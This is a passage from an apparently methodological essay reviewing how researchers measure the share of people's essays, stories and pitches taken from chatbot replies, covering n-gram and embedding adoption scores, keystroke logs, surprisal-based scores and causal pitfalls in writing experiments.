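The score is 30/60, or 50%. A search for ten-word sequences would probably miss the second sentence. It might also attribute much of the third to the model, an error the embedding version avoids. The fourth sentence shows a drawback of an all-or-nothing threshold, because a rise in similarity from 0.83 to 0.85 would add ten words to the model's share.

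The looser comparison also produces false matches that exact matching would avoid. In the pitch experiment, a person might write "Its 5× optical zoom brings distant scenes closer" and the chatbot might write "Get closer to faraway scenes with 5× optical zoom". Exact matching with n = 3 finds only "5× optical zoom". If the similarity between the two sentences reaches 0.85, the embedding version counts all eight of the person's words as the model's.

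The prompt check offers less protection here than it seems to, because prompts are often instructions and lists that don't resemble finished sentences. A writer may ask for a story about a girl who finds a letter behind a stove, dislike the draft, and then write the scene alone. The writer's sentence "I found the letter behind the stove" could easily be close to a sentence in the reply but too different from the request for the prompt check to match it. The method would then credit the model with an event the writer invented.

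Embeddings can also put sentences close together when they make opposite claims. "The city should accept the offer" and "The city should reject the offer" differ by only one word. Jo and Raghavan, who use embeddings to measure diversity, note that embeddings mix meaning with style and have no dimensions that a reader can interpret. A sceptical reader can check an n-gram match by looking up the identical words, but has to judge whether a resemblance scored at 0.87 amounts to borrowing.

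Jo and Raghavan chose the threshold to exclude "generic topical similarity", but they report no test of whether it does. Their embedding and n-gram scores are highly correlated, but both methods find sentences copied word for word, and these shared matches can keep the scores correlated even if the embedding method's extra matches are only similar in topic. A better check would be to read the sentences that only the embedding method attributes to the model, and to run the same procedure on texts written without a model for a baseline.

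Even a perfect sentence comparison would miss a borrowed plot idea. If a chatbot suggests that the narrator's brother wrote the letter, the writer may develop it over ten sentences, none of which resembles the suggestion.

### Counting shared words

The study of the water-contamination essays matched words more loosely and compared the results with a log of pasting. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use the chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it.

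They measured textual overlap by adding up the words each essay sentence shares with its closest reply sentence and dividing the total by the essay's length. To measure copying, they checked which pasted fragments came from a reply and counted the matching words in the essay.

| Time and access | Participants | Pasted from a reply | Had textual overlap | Mean overlap among those with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
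| 10 minutes, first third | 39 | 8% | 72% | 38.8% |
| 10 minutes, throughout | 50 | 6% | 64% | 50.7% |
| 10 minutes, last third | 50 | 4% | 70% | 39.5% |
| 30 minutes, first third | 51 | 14% | 94% | 36.0% |
| 30 minutes, throughout | 52 | 12% | 85% | 49.2% |
| 30 minutes, last third | 48 | 15% | 75% | 34.2% |

Among the 290 people with access, 28 (10%) pasted something from a reply, while 223 (77%) had some overlap. The researchers suggest that participants may have been influenced by replies they did not copy. That is plausible, but the overlap figures are weak evidence for it.

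One problem is that function words such as "the" and "is" can match even when two sentences make different points. For example, an essay might contain the sentence "The city should reject the offer because the water is not safe", and a reply the sentence "The company says the money is enough, but the city is not convinced". They have no three-word sequence in common, but they share "the" three times, as well as "city", "is" and "not". That is six of the essay sentence's 12 words, or 50%, about as high as the highest average in the table. The researchers don't mention requiring a minimum run of words or removing common ones.

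The share of participants with overlap may be even less informative, because an essay would almost always share at least one word with a reply on the same subject. Unless the researchers applied a minimum overlap that they don't describe, the participants without overlap were probably those who never received a reply. The range of 64% to 94% would then mainly reflect how many people used the chatbot.

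Shared documents inflate the overlap further. Participants read seven documents about the contamination, including a map, a leaked cost estimate and a brochure on the chemical's toxicity. The researchers had loaded all seven into the chatbot and told it to answer from them. An essay and a chatbot reply would therefore both name the company, the town and the chemical even if the writer had ignored the reply.

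Longer conversations also raise the overlap, because the method keeps the best match for each sentence and every new reply adds candidates. This may partly explain why people with access throughout had the highest averages. The researchers attribute the result to greater reliance on the chatbot, which may also be true.

A baseline would help separate these explanations, but the group without access doesn't provide one. The paper's table gives that group 0% because its members had no replies to compare with. The researchers could compare those 103 essays with replies that other participants received. If the average overlap were 35%, most of the measured overlap would not be due to copying.

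Participants' accounts suggest that some of the overlap came from copying. Among people who had ten minutes and access to the chatbot throughout, 26% described putting its text directly into their essays, but the log shows that only 6% pasted. Some who described this but did not paste may have typed the text by hand.

### Counting shared arguments

The same researchers also compared ideas. The task comes with a complete list of the valid arguments that the seven documents support. A language model marked which of these arguments appeared in each essay and in each set of replies. One of the researchers checked the model's judgements for a sample of 100 participants and agreed with about 95% of them, for both essays and replies. Arguments that appeared in both the essay and the writer's replies counted as overlapping, and the essay's other arguments counted as unique.

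This method would find P31's borrowed argument, which n-gram matching mostly misses. By this method's count, people without access had on average 2.10 more unique arguments with 30 minutes instead of 10, and people with access in the last third had 1.80 more. The increase was 0.28 for those with access in the first third and 0.07 for those with access throughout. The researchers conclude that early access may have limited people's own deliberation.

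They also warn that participants may have reached the same arguments independently. This must have happened often, since the writer and the chatbot worked from the same documents and the list of possible arguments was fixed. The definition of "unique" also makes the comparison harder. Every argument from a person without access counts as unique, because there were no chatbot replies for it to overlap with. When participants had 30 minutes and access throughout, the replies contained an average of 6.73 valid arguments, so an argument the writer had found by reading was quite likely to appear in them too and count as overlapping.

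Counting shared arguments has the same weakness as searching for short n-grams, and the problem is worse. A task may allow thousands of different sentences but only a few good reasons for or against an offer.

### Pasted text and matching text side by side

*Who Thinks First?*, an October 2026 study from Google DeepMind, avoids the problem of function words by requiring a match of at least eight consecutive words. It also measures reuse of the chatbot's replies separately from reuse of the assigned readings. Each of its 398 participants wrote an essay of at least 200 words on the four-day workweek, using summaries of four sources.

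One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. The other two groups began with a chatbot that would discuss the essay but not write it. In the Engage-to-Unlock group, the chatbot's writing mode became available once the participant's essay contained a position and a supporting claim. Participants in the Time-Matched group were scheduled to get the writing mode after the same delay as a participant in the Engage-to-Unlock group, whatever they had done by then.

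The researchers report three measures. "Pasted" is the percentage of participants who pasted from the source at least once, even if they later deleted the text. "Matched" is the percentage of essays with at least one run of eight or more words from the source. "Coverage" is the average share of an essay's words in such runs.

| Group | Source | Pasted | Matched | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot (98 people) | Replies | 40.8% | 71.4% | 47.16% |
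| | Readings | 8.2% | 39.8% | 2.94% |
| Engage-to-Unlock (107) | Replies | 29.9% | 46.7% | 27.32% |
| | Readings | 12.1% | 47.7% | 4.46% |
| Time-Matched (94) | Replies | 25.5% | 38.3% | 24.51% |
| | Readings | 11.7% | 52.1% | 5.39% |
| No AI (99) | Readings | 15.2% | 46.5% | 4.88% |

No single column would be enough, because in the Engage-to-Unlock group almost the same share of essays matched the replies as matched the readings, but the replies covered six times as much of the text. Essays without a match have zero coverage, so dividing average coverage by the share of essays with a match gives the average for the matched essays. In the ordinary chatbot group, essays that matched the replies took about 66% of their words from them on average. Essays that matched the readings took about 7% from the readings, which suggests a quoted phrase or two.

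Measuring the readings separately also puts an upper limit on how much they could distort the figures for the replies. If a reply repeats a sentence from a reading and the essay contains it too, the sentence counts towards both figures. In the ordinary chatbot group, the readings covered only 2.94% of the average essay, so passages of eight or more words from the readings can explain at most about 3 of the 47 percentage points for the replies.

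With the ordinary chatbot, 70 essays matched a reply but only 40 people had pasted from one, so at least 30 people had a match without a logged paste from the chatbot. Retyping is one likely reason. Among people without AI, at least 31 of 99 had an eight-word match with the readings but no paste from them, so people evidently reproduce phrases of this length from text on the screen.

But the chatbot may have copied some of the matching text from the participant. It could read the essay as it developed, so it could quote a sentence while commenting on it, and that sentence would then appear in both the reply and the final essay. The paper describes no equivalent of Jo and Raghavan's prompt check, which would in any case miss sentences that the model had read only in the editor. The problem is probably greatest in the two groups that began with the discussion mode, where most prompts went to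 a chatbot meant to discuss the draft.

The researchers could correct this with their own data, since the interface logged every insertion and deletion.

### What a keystroke log can settle

*NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 77 students writing an essay on automation with ChatGPT available. The log records each insertion, deletion, copy and paste, with its time and the state of the essay afterwards. A replay tool shows the essay being written alongside the ChatGPT conversation. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (Jelson, Manesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the same task and a group of students with the same ages and genders, so the two papers evidently draw on the same sessions.

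With such a log, a researcher can trace the history of a passage:

| What the records contain | Most likely history |
|---|---|
| The writer pasted the words from a reply and never deleted them | Copied, and still in the text |
| The writer pasted from a reply, but the submission has no match | Copied, then deleted or heavily rewritten |
| The writer typed a long matching passage after the reply appeared | Retyped from the reply |
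| The writer typed a long matching passage before the reply appeared | The writer's wording, which the model repeated |
| The essay and the reply share an idea but no wording | Cannot be determined |

Only the third row needs much judgement. A short typed phrase that matches an earlier reply may be a coincidence, but someone who types 40 words in the same order as the reply is almost certainly reading from it.

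A paste log can also mislead if a researcher uses it alone. Jelson and colleagues calculate a Human Contribution Ratio from four totals. HA and HD are the words that the student typed and later deleted, while GP and GD are the words that the student pasted from ChatGPT and later deleted:

Human Contribution Ratio = (HA − HD) / ((HA − HD) + (GP − GD))

Suppose a student writes 400 words, asks ChatGPT to proofread them, deletes the draft and pastes in the corrected version, also 400 words long. HA, HD and GP are all 400, and GD is 0. The ratio is 0, as if the student had written nothing. Jelson and colleagues point out this flaw and add a second measure, the Human Edit Ratio, which counts all the work done in the editor:

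Human Edit Ratio = (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD)

For the proofread essay this gives 800/1,200, or 0.67. The edit ratio separates two groups of students whose final essays were almost entirely pasted text, with average contribution ratios of 0.01 and 0.09. The average edit ratio was 0.06 for the 14 students whom Jelson and colleagues call Vibe Writers, and 0.64 for the 11 Drafters, who had often written a draft and then replaced it with ChatGPT's version.

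The edit ratio shows that the student did some work, but a researcher also needs the transcript to tell whose words are in the essay. If ChatGPT changed 20 widely spaced words in the 400-word draft, the prompt check with n = 3 would attribute 60 of 398 sequences, or 15%, to the model. That is higher than the true share of 5%, but far closer than the 100% that the paste log implies.

Jelson and colleagues report that 15 of the 77 students submitted essays written entirely by ChatGPT. They measured this by pasted words, so the 15 could include a student who wrote a draft, had ChatGPT proofread it, and pasted it back. ChatGPT produced 87.1% of the 641 words in P74's essay over 11 prompts, but in one prompt P74 supplied a sentence on tasks that need no human intelligence and asked for something like it. If ChatGPT used the sentence unchanged, it counts as ChatGPT's under the paste log but as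 P74's under the prompt check.

Researchers can also use the log to correct what they might assume from the prompts. Students pasted text from replies 14 times when they had asked only for ideas, facts or an outline. P57 and P77 both asked for a complete essay, but P57 pasted nothing and wrote a different one. P77 pasted the result at the end of the session, which appears as a single jump in the graph of the essay's length.

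### Text from tools outside the record

All of these studies tried to keep out other tools, some more strictly than others. Jelson and colleagues asked students to use only the ChatGPT provided. The water-contamination study warned participants that they would get an alert if they left the page. *Who Thinks First?* disabled copying into or out of the study window, which also made it harder to give the task to an outside chatbot.

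If writers can paste text from outside sources, a log can at least measure how much they paste. The NIRVANA dataset has separate columns for words added from external sources and for those later deleted. The Human Contribution Ratio has no term for these words, so anyone who uses it should check those columns first.

Someone can also read a text from a phone and type it in. Jo and Raghavan looked for this among the people who wrote without a chatbot, using the five-second snapshots to measure how often each person paused or revised. Only one person fell below their threshold. They could not tell whether this was a very confident writer or someone copying from another device, so they paid the participant and left the text out of the analysis. They acknowledge that a sophisticated participant could imitate the usual pauses and revisions.

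If the writer had a chatbot, its transcript can help explain a passage typed without hesitation. If the passage matches a saved reply, the writer probably retyped it. If it matches nothing, it may have come from an outside tool, or the writer may be fluent.

### Reading a reply and writing from memory

Writing logs don't record what a person remembers. Jelson and colleagues count all typed words as the student's but acknowledge that some may paraphrase ChatGPT's reply, since the keystrokes are the same in both cases. In their replays, one student, P47, pasted the assignment into ChatGPT, drew ideas from the answer and then composed the essay alone. The word counts place P47 among the students who wrote nearly everything themselves.

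P57's essay is harder to judge. Jelson and colleagues think many of its ideas may have come from the generated essay, and they call tracing such ideas an open challenge. They suggest measuring how similar replies and essays are in meaning, which would bring back the false matches of the embedding score. The assignment offered three perspectives on automation, so any two essays on it are likely to share some ideas.

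The order of events gives better evidence than similarity alone. In the water-contamination study, people who had the chatbot only for the last third of their time had already worked without it, and the researchers saved each essay just before access began. In the 30-minute group, 15 of the 48 participants made their essays less one-sided during the last ten minutes. Eight of these 15, including P31, had made only arguments against the offer until then, and they added about two arguments each in its favour that also appeared in the chatbot's replies to them. They had read the documents for 20 minutes without using those arguments, so the chatbot is a likely source, though some may have planned to add the other side at the end.

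The timing in a writing log is stronger evidence that an argument didn't come from the chatbot than that it did. An argument that was in the essay before the chatbot's first reply cannot have come from the chatbot. But when an argument appears a minute after a reply, the writer may have taken it from the reply, found it in the documents or thought of it independently, and the log will look the same in all three cases.

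## What adoption scores have found in writing experiments

Many of the errors in an adoption score matter less when a researcher compares two groups of writers than when they estimate how much one person copied. If accidental matches and edits distort both groups' scores equally, the group with the higher scores probably reused more of the model's wording. Jo and Raghavan mainly use their score for such comparisons.

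### Two trials with two rewards

In both of their trials, Jo and Raghavan randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in whether people had a chatbot and whether they were promised a bonus for originality or for technical quality. Each group had 50 people in the story trial and 100 in the pitch trial. Pitch writers had nine minutes and no separate planning phase. Everyone with a chatbot had to use it at least once but could ignore what it wrote.

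For the stories, the originality groups were told to imagine a competition with thousands of entries, in which only the most original would earn a bonus. The quality groups were told to imagine the first assignment of a writing course and aim for an A. Any number of them could earn the bonus by meeting a rubric on organization and grammar. The rubric for the pitches instead covered clarity and whether the product information was accurate and complete. Everyone received the same small bonus after the writing was over.

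Only one of the two rewards is competitive and scarce, so they differ in more than originality. Any difference in copying is the combined effect of all these differences.

The trials' main outcome was diversity, measured by how similar the texts in each group were to one another. Texts written with a chatbot were more alike on most of the embedding measures. The originality reward clearly reduced this similarity among pitch writers with a chatbot. By one measure, it offset 74% of the chatbot's effect, give or take 35 percentage points. For stories, it offset 30%, give or take 85 points, which is compatible with no effect. A language model that graded the texts gave somewhat lower marks for technical quality to those written under the originality reward.

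### How much the writers copied

In the story trial, scores peaked near 0 and near 1 under both rewards. An earlier version of the paper reports 37 writers below 0.2 and 27 above 0.8, which leaves 36 of the 100 in between. More writers scored below 0.2, and fewer above 0.8, with the originality reward than with the other.

In the pitch trial, the median score was 0.67 with the originality reward and 0.87 with the quality reward.

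The low adopters in the story trial still sent the chatbot almost three prompts each and spent about three minutes writing them. They were more likely than high adopters to ask for a full draft, but followed up on it far less often. Several said the drafts disappointed them, and one, a novelist, objected to any use of AI for creative writing.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) found a similar split in a security operations center, where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks and an AI system drafts the report that closes each case. Across 108 reports, the median share of the draft that analysts kept was 96.7%, with one cluster near 100% and a smaller one around 50%. The lower cluster does not mean that half the text was copied, because a score of 50% on that measure indicates that the analyst rewrote the report from scratch.

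### The effect of the reward on copying

Writers were randomly assigned the reward they were offered, so a difference in scores between the reward groups is evidence that the reward had an effect. Jo and Raghavan removed some participants after assignment, for inactivity and similar reasons, but the numbers were close in the two chatbot groups (8 and 10 in the story trial, 9 and 8 in the pitch trial). They did not plan the adoption analysis in advance, and they report no significance test for the difference in scores.

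The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because the median of a two-peaked distribution can move a long way when only a few people change their behaviour. If 55 of 100 writers score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the median is 0.9. If ten of the high scorers switch to 0.1, the median drops to 0.1, while the mean falls only from 0.54 to 0.46. Reports of such scores should give the mean, or the share of writers in each peak, as well as the median.

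The comparison also assumes that the score's error is about the same in both groups, and there are two reasons to doubt this for the pitches. The first is that participants rewarded for originality often described adding their own touches, and scattered edits lower the n-gram share sharply. Suppose two writers each copy a whole pitch, then one replaces 4.5% of the words at random and the other replaces 12.5%. With n = 3, they would score about 0.87 and 0.67, the same as the two medians, although the difference in copied words is only 8 percentage points. In that case, the reward would have affected how much people edited the model's text rather than whether they used it.

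The other is the product information. The quality rubric rewarded writers for including the camera's specifications, which a chatbot is likely to list too, so writers rewarded for quality may have had more accidental three-word matches. The pitches written without a chatbot somewhat support this, because they shared more wording with one another under the quality reward than under the originality reward.

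Jo and Raghavan's recalculation with n = 10 helps with the second problem, because a bare specification is too short to match at that length. However, the paper shows the new distribution only as a chart, without medians. Longer sequences also make the first problem worse. With n = 10, the two invented writers would score about 0.63 and 0.26, a gap of 37 points instead of 20. Word coverage with n = 3 would put them at 95% and 84%, much closer to the truth.

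A separate baseline for each reward group, of the kind Welzel and Vincent used, would show how much of the gap comes from accidental matches.

The direction of the result is plausible in any case. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 149 people in India and the United States wrote short pieces with AI suggestions. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, taken from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. Seeing these values reduced the AI-generated share of the final text by an average of 20%. As in the reward comparison, the researchers assigned the conditions and measured the share as an outcome, which is the use that suits adoption scores best.

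### Comparing high and low adopters

These results do not establish that copying made the writing less varied. Jo and Raghavan split the writers who had a chatbot into halves at the median adoption score and compared the similarity of texts within each half. The table shows differences in average similarity, measured with one of their embedding models. A positive number means that the first group's texts were more alike, and an asterisk marks p < 0.05.

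| Trial | Groups compared | All chatbot users | Low adopters | High adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Chatbot minus no chatbot, originality reward | 0.043* | 0.025 | 0.064* |
| Stories | Chatbot minus no chatbot, quality reward | 0.062* | 0.059* | 0.065* |
| Stories | Quality minus originality reward, all with chatbot | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.005 |
| Pitches | Chatbot minus no chatbot, originality reward | 0.030 | 0.019 | 0.044* |
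| Pitches | Chatbot minus no chatbot, quality reward | 0.117* | 0.103* | 0.129* |
| Pitches | Quality minus originality reward, all with chatbot | 0.082* | 0.079* | 0.080* |

High adopters' texts were more alike than low adopters' texts in every comparison with unaided writers. But low adopters with the quality reward also wrote more similar texts than people without a chatbot, especially in the pitch trial. The two reward groups in that trial had median adoption scores of 0.67 and 0.87, so the cutoff between low and high adopters was at least 0.67, and someone who took 60% of a pitch from the model could count as a low adopter.

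The last row gives little support to the idea that the originality reward worked by reducing copying. If it had, the gap between the two rewards should shrink among writers with similar adoption scores, but it hardly changes, from 0.082 overall to 0.079 and 0.080 in the two halves. This doesn't refute the idea, because each half still covers a range of scores and the quality group may have copied more within it. The earlier version of the paper, which covered only the stories, said that the shift in adoption "explains" the gap in diversity, but the current version calls the analysis purely descriptive.

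This caution is needed because the reward affects adoption. Random assignment makes the reward groups comparable, but it doesn't make the high adopters in one group comparable to the high adopters in the other, or to the low adopters. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states the general rule that comparing groups at the same value of a variable measured after treatment has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged.

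An invented example shows what can go wrong. Each reward group has 100 writers of three types. Each type writes stories of a fixed originality, on a scale from 0 to 10, regardless of the reward or how much they copy.

| Type of writer | Writers per group | Originality of story | Copies under quality reward | Copies under originality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 40 | 2 | yes | yes |
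| Copies unless rewarded for originality | 20 | 5 | yes | no |
| Never copies | 40 | 8 | no | no |

The average originality is 5 under both rewards because the reward doesn't change anyone's story. Among writers who copied, the average is 3 under the quality reward and 2 under the originality reward. Among those who didn't, it is 8 and 7. A researcher who compared writers with the same adoption level would conclude that rewarding originality reduces it. They would also find that copiers score five points lower than non-copiers under each reward, although copying has no effect in this example.

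The real writers may well have differed in such ways. The novelist who refused to use the drafts would probably have written an unusual story with or without a chatbot. People without a firm plan for their story may have been more willing to accept a draft and also more likely to write something conventional on their own.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them a chatbot. They classed 28 of the 55 as light users, based on the writers' own reports and a check of the transcripts, and the rest as extensive users. They report that extensive use led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. But the writers chose how much to use the chatbot, and people with no strong view on the question may be more inclined to let it write the essay.

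Another part of their study avoids this problem. They took 86 student essays from 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision, and had three language models revise the same drafts using the same feedback. The models changed the meaning more than the students did. The kind of person who uses a chatbot can't explain this difference, because both revisions start from the same essay. But the comparison shows what models do to a text when nobody reviews their changes, and most of Jo and Raghavan's participants didn't work that way.

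There is also a way to learn something from groups formed after treatment without pretending that they are comparable. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) proposes calculating a range for the effect in such a group instead of a single value, and its method works even if only treated people have a value for the variable. That fits a comparison of writers with and without a chatbot, since only the former have an adoption score. If p is the share of people who would become high adopters when given a chatbot, then

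average effect = p × effect on high adopters + (1 − p) × effect on low adopters

Suppose the chatbot raises quality marks by 0.4 points on average and half the writers are high adopters. If it raises low adopters' marks by an average of between 0 and 0.2 points, it must raise high adopters' marks by an average of between 0.6 and 0.8. This is the chatbot's whole effect on that type of person, which may include help other than supplying text to copy. To isolate the effect of copying, an experimenter would have to assign it, for example by giving everyone the same draft and telling a random half to write their own version without reusing its sentences.

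### Experience with AI

Jo and Raghavan also found that high adopters had more experience of writing with AI than low adopters in both trials. On a scale from 0 to 4, high adopters rated this experience at 1.84 on average in the story trial, compared with 1.26 for low adopters. In the pitch trial, the averages were 2.14 and 1.68. High adopters also had more general experience with AI in the story trial (2.30 compared with 1.90), but the two groups hardly differed in the pitch trial (2.63 compared with 2.57).

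Jo and Raghavan suggest that familiarity brings greater trust and reliance. But they asked about experience after the writing task, and someone who had just produced a good pitch with a chatbot might feel more familiar with such tools than someone who had given up on using one. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (2023) concludes that, without further assumptions, dividing participants into subgroups by answers collected after treatment can provide only limited information about how an effect differs between those subgroups. However, asking people about AI before the task may influence how they then use it. A separate survey some days earlier would reduce both problems.

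### Wording that diverged and meaning that did not

The story trial also shows that a score based on wording can miss similarity that an embedding measure detects. On self-BLEU, which measures shared short word sequences, the chatbot's first drafts scored about 0.02 higher than unaided stories under both rewards, while the final stories scored practically the same as unaided ones. On the embedding measure in the table, the final stories kept about 20% of the first drafts' excess over unaided stories under the originality reward and 32% under the quality reward.

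The writers may still have been using the model's words, because Self-BLEU compares writers with one another, whereas an adoption score compares each writer with that writer's own chatbot replies. Even the high adopters' stories had no excess overlap in wording. Two people who each copy most of a story from different replies can end up with stories that share few phrases but follow the kind of plot the chatbot tends to produce.

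A group can therefore have high adoption scores even when its wording is as varied as that of unaided writers. The scores are at best an indirect sign of the resemblance that persisted in the stories.

For pitches, by contrast, the excess in self-BLEU fell from 0.122 to 0.033 under the originality reward and from 0.114 to 0.052 under the quality reward, but remained statistically significant under both. Writers had less time and less room to rephrase, and some of the shared wording from the first drafts remained.

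### A warning about AI detection

Tabach tested whether people copy less when they expect someone to check. Twenty-one writers, mostly recruited from Tabach's network, wrote 41 opinion pieces for or against remote work with a chatbot available. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, and nine did not. Assignment alternated by participant number, although the abstract describes it as random.

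The median overlap score was 0.978 without the warning and 0.953 with it. Tabach considers the sample too small for statistical tests on the two groups, and the similar medians are weak evidence that the warning had no effect. Thirty-five of the 41 pieces scored above 0.6, many of them close to 1. When most scores are that high, several writers can stop using the chatbot without changing the median much. Something like this seems to have happened, since Tabach reports that several writers abandoned the chatbot, all of them in the warned group.

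The warned writers also spent longer on each piece, an average of 693 seconds compared with 571, and exchanged more messages with the chatbot. The adoption score does not measure this extra work if the writer then pastes in the chatbot's reply. The story writers in Jo and Raghavan's study spent up to 50% more time on their prompts when rewarded for originality, and their adoption scores do not reflect that effort either.

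In a second phase, 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time. Tabach infers that the judges noticed something that overlap scores and measures of style miss. But part of the result comes from one warned writer who never sent the chatbot a message. Judges chose that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without this writer, the figure drops to 52.1%, about half as far above chance. An overlap score identifies such pieces with a value near zero, but a comparison of medians hides them.

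## Whether an adoption score can establish authorship

An adoption score measures only whose wording a text uses. Someone who says that a model wrote 70% of a text may mean its wording, but they may instead mean who supplied the ideas, who feels that the text is theirs, or who counts as the author in law or under an institution's rules.

The share of a text's wording that came from a chatbot can differ greatly from the share of its ideas that did, as two hypothetical writers show. The first wants to stop a town from closing its library on Saturdays and gives a chatbot notes containing every point: there is no school library, parents work on weekdays, and closing would save just $9,000. The chatbot turns the notes into a 200-word letter, and the writer replaces the first 60 words and sends the rest unchanged. The second writer asks a chatbot for a story, and it drafts one about a lighthouse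 keeper who forges letters from a dead brother. This writer closes the chat and retells the plot, scene by scene, in new sentences.

| Question | Letter | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Whose wording is it? | About 70% the model's | The writer's |
| Who supplied the ideas? | The writer | Mostly the model |
| Who feels that it is theirs? | Only the writer can say | Only the writer can say |
| Who is the author under the rules? | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |
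| Adoption score with n = 3 | About 0.70 | Near 0 |

### From matching sequences to "the model wrote it"

To get from the letter's score to the conclusion that the model wrote 70% of it, a reader has to accept five premises:

1. About 70% of the letter's n-grams occur in a reply and not in the prompt for that reply.
2. The writer took them from the reply and did not arrive at the same words by chance or from a shared source.
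3. The model composed them and was not repeating words from a draft or an earlier prompt.
4. The share of n-grams is close to the share of words.
5. Whoever composed the words of a text wrote the text.

Anyone with the transcript can check the count. A researcher can also measure accidental matches, search the earlier drafts and recalculate the score as word coverage. The letter's score would pass all of these checks, because the copied part is a single block of 140 words.

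The premise that composing the words is the same as writing the text fails. It is a definition, so no measurement can confirm it, and people don't apply it consistently. A court interpreter chooses every English word of a witness's testimony, but nobody attributes the testimony to the interpreter. A novel's translator also works from someone else's content but does get credit for the translation. The letter writer is the author in the sense of having made the case for the library.

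The model contributed to the story's plot, but hardly any of the story's word sequences match the model's output, so the score doesn't support the claim that the model wrote it. Readers are more likely to make the opposite mistake and infer from the lack of matches that the model wrote none of the story. That inference also defines authorship by matching word sequences, so it is right about the sentences but overlooks the plot.

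A narrower conclusion, that about 70% of the letter's wording came from the model, doesn't need the definition at all.

### When a match is strong evidence

Evidence that wording in a single passage was copied can be very strong. It is strongest when a long, unusual sequence appears first in a model's reply and in no earlier prompt, draft or assigned reading. Such a match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the sequence's absence from the earlier material makes it unlikely that the model got it from the writer or that both took it from the same source.

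Bayes' theorem shows how strong such evidence is:

odds of copying after the match = odds before × (chance of the match if copied / chance if not)

Suppose that before looking at a 25-word passage, a researcher puts the odds that the writer copied it at 1 to 9. Suppose also that a copied passage is certain to match, while an independently written one has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching. If the passage matches, the odds that it was copied rise to about 11,000 to 1. Even if the researcher has underestimated the chance of a coincidental match a hundredfold, and it is really 1 in 1,000, the odds of copying are still about 111 to 1.

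This certainty applies only to the passage, which is 8% of a 300-word text. A score of 0.70 combines many sequences, and the evidence for some of them will be much weaker. The passage may also express a point that the writer had dictated.

### A score based on predicting the text

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026) proposed a rival score that would give the letter writer credit for those notes. It is the prediction-based score that Amin and colleagues tested with random codes. A language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, given the text before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the word's *surprisal*, which is high for words that are hard to guess. If I(y) is the total surprisal of text y without the prompt and I(y | x) is the total with prompt x, then

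human contribution = 1 − I(y | x) / I(y)

A text with a surprisal of 100 units without the prompt and 40 with it scores 0.6. The library notes make "Saturdays" and "$9,000" much easier to predict, so the letter writer gets credit that they would not get under an n-gram rule. The story writer would get a low score, because a request for a story does little to predict the sentences that this person later composed, and most of them would be counted as the model's. The score was designed for text that a model generates, so this case is outside its intended use.

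Xie and colleagues supported the score with evidence that it falls as people supply less of the text and that it agreed with 96% of human judgements about pairs of texts. Amin and colleagues found the same order on 30 news articles. The average score was 0.85 when the model polished a complete draft, 0.71 when it expanded a summary, 0.54 when it had only a title and 0.49 when it had only a subject. But people who supply less text in these tests also supply less substance, so the results can't show whether the score measures text or substance.

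Random codes show that a high adoption score does not establish authorship. These are meaningless strings, such as "PX-7A9-A11", that the model copies from the prompt. With one model, a title and eight such strings scored about 0.75, higher than a summary of the article's key ideas did.

Amin and colleagues then attached eight strings to a finished article and changed only the prompt given to the scoring program. The same model's articles averaged 0.68 with the matching strings in the prompt, about 0.43 with different strings of the same form, and 0.17 with no strings. Across seven models and 300 articles, including the matching strings in the prompt raised the score in all 2,100 cases.

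The cause is that the score is an average weighted by surprisal. In one of Amin and colleagues' examples, the body of an article has 400 units of surprisal and a score of 0.40 on its own. A line of copied strings has 100 units and a score of 0.95. The whole article then scores

0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

Eight random strings accounted for about half the surprisal of a 200-word article because such strings are so hard to guess. Ignoring them would not solve the problem, because names, quotations and measurements also add disproportionate surprisal, and a person may have contributed those.

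An n-gram score counts every sequence equally, so a few unusual ones cannot dominate it. But it also gives the $9,000 saving, which may be the letter's best argument, no more weight than "we are writing to".

### One transcript, two histories

Amin and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method that relies on the transcript alone. A transcript contains the writer's prompt but does not show who composed it. Suppose that the person's contribution to the final text is c if they composed the prompt, and 0 if another model wrote it and they pasted it in. The transcript is the same in both cases, so any method must return the same estimate, a. Its error is |a − c| in one case and |a| in the other. By the triangle inequality,

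|a − c| + |a| ≥ c

Because the two errors add up to at least c, the estimate must be wrong by at least c/2, half the contribution, in at least one of the cases. Answering c/2 gives the smallest possible worst-case error, since it is wrong by exactly c/2 in both cases. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the average errors also add up to at least c. A better language model might help estimate which history is more common, but it can't determine which one occurred.

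If 60% of a submission's wording comes from the model's replies and 40% repeats a paragraph from the writer's first prompt, Jo and Raghavan's rule gives a score of about 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for the writer. That is correct if the writer composed the paragraph. If it came from another chatbot, the writer's true share is 0 and the estimate is off by 0.40, twice the lowest worst-case error any method can achieve. Always estimating the writer's share as 0.20 would achieve that minimum, but the estimate would be off by 0.20 in both cases. The n-gram rule in effect assumes the more likely history, that the writer composed the paragraph, which is usually sensible.

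The bound depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. If the question is only how much of the submission appeared first in the recorded replies, the answer is the same for both histories and the bound is zero. The bound becomes a problem when someone treats the remaining 40% as proof of the person's own work. A transcript records the model's output directly, so it is better evidence that the model produced a passage than that the person composed one.

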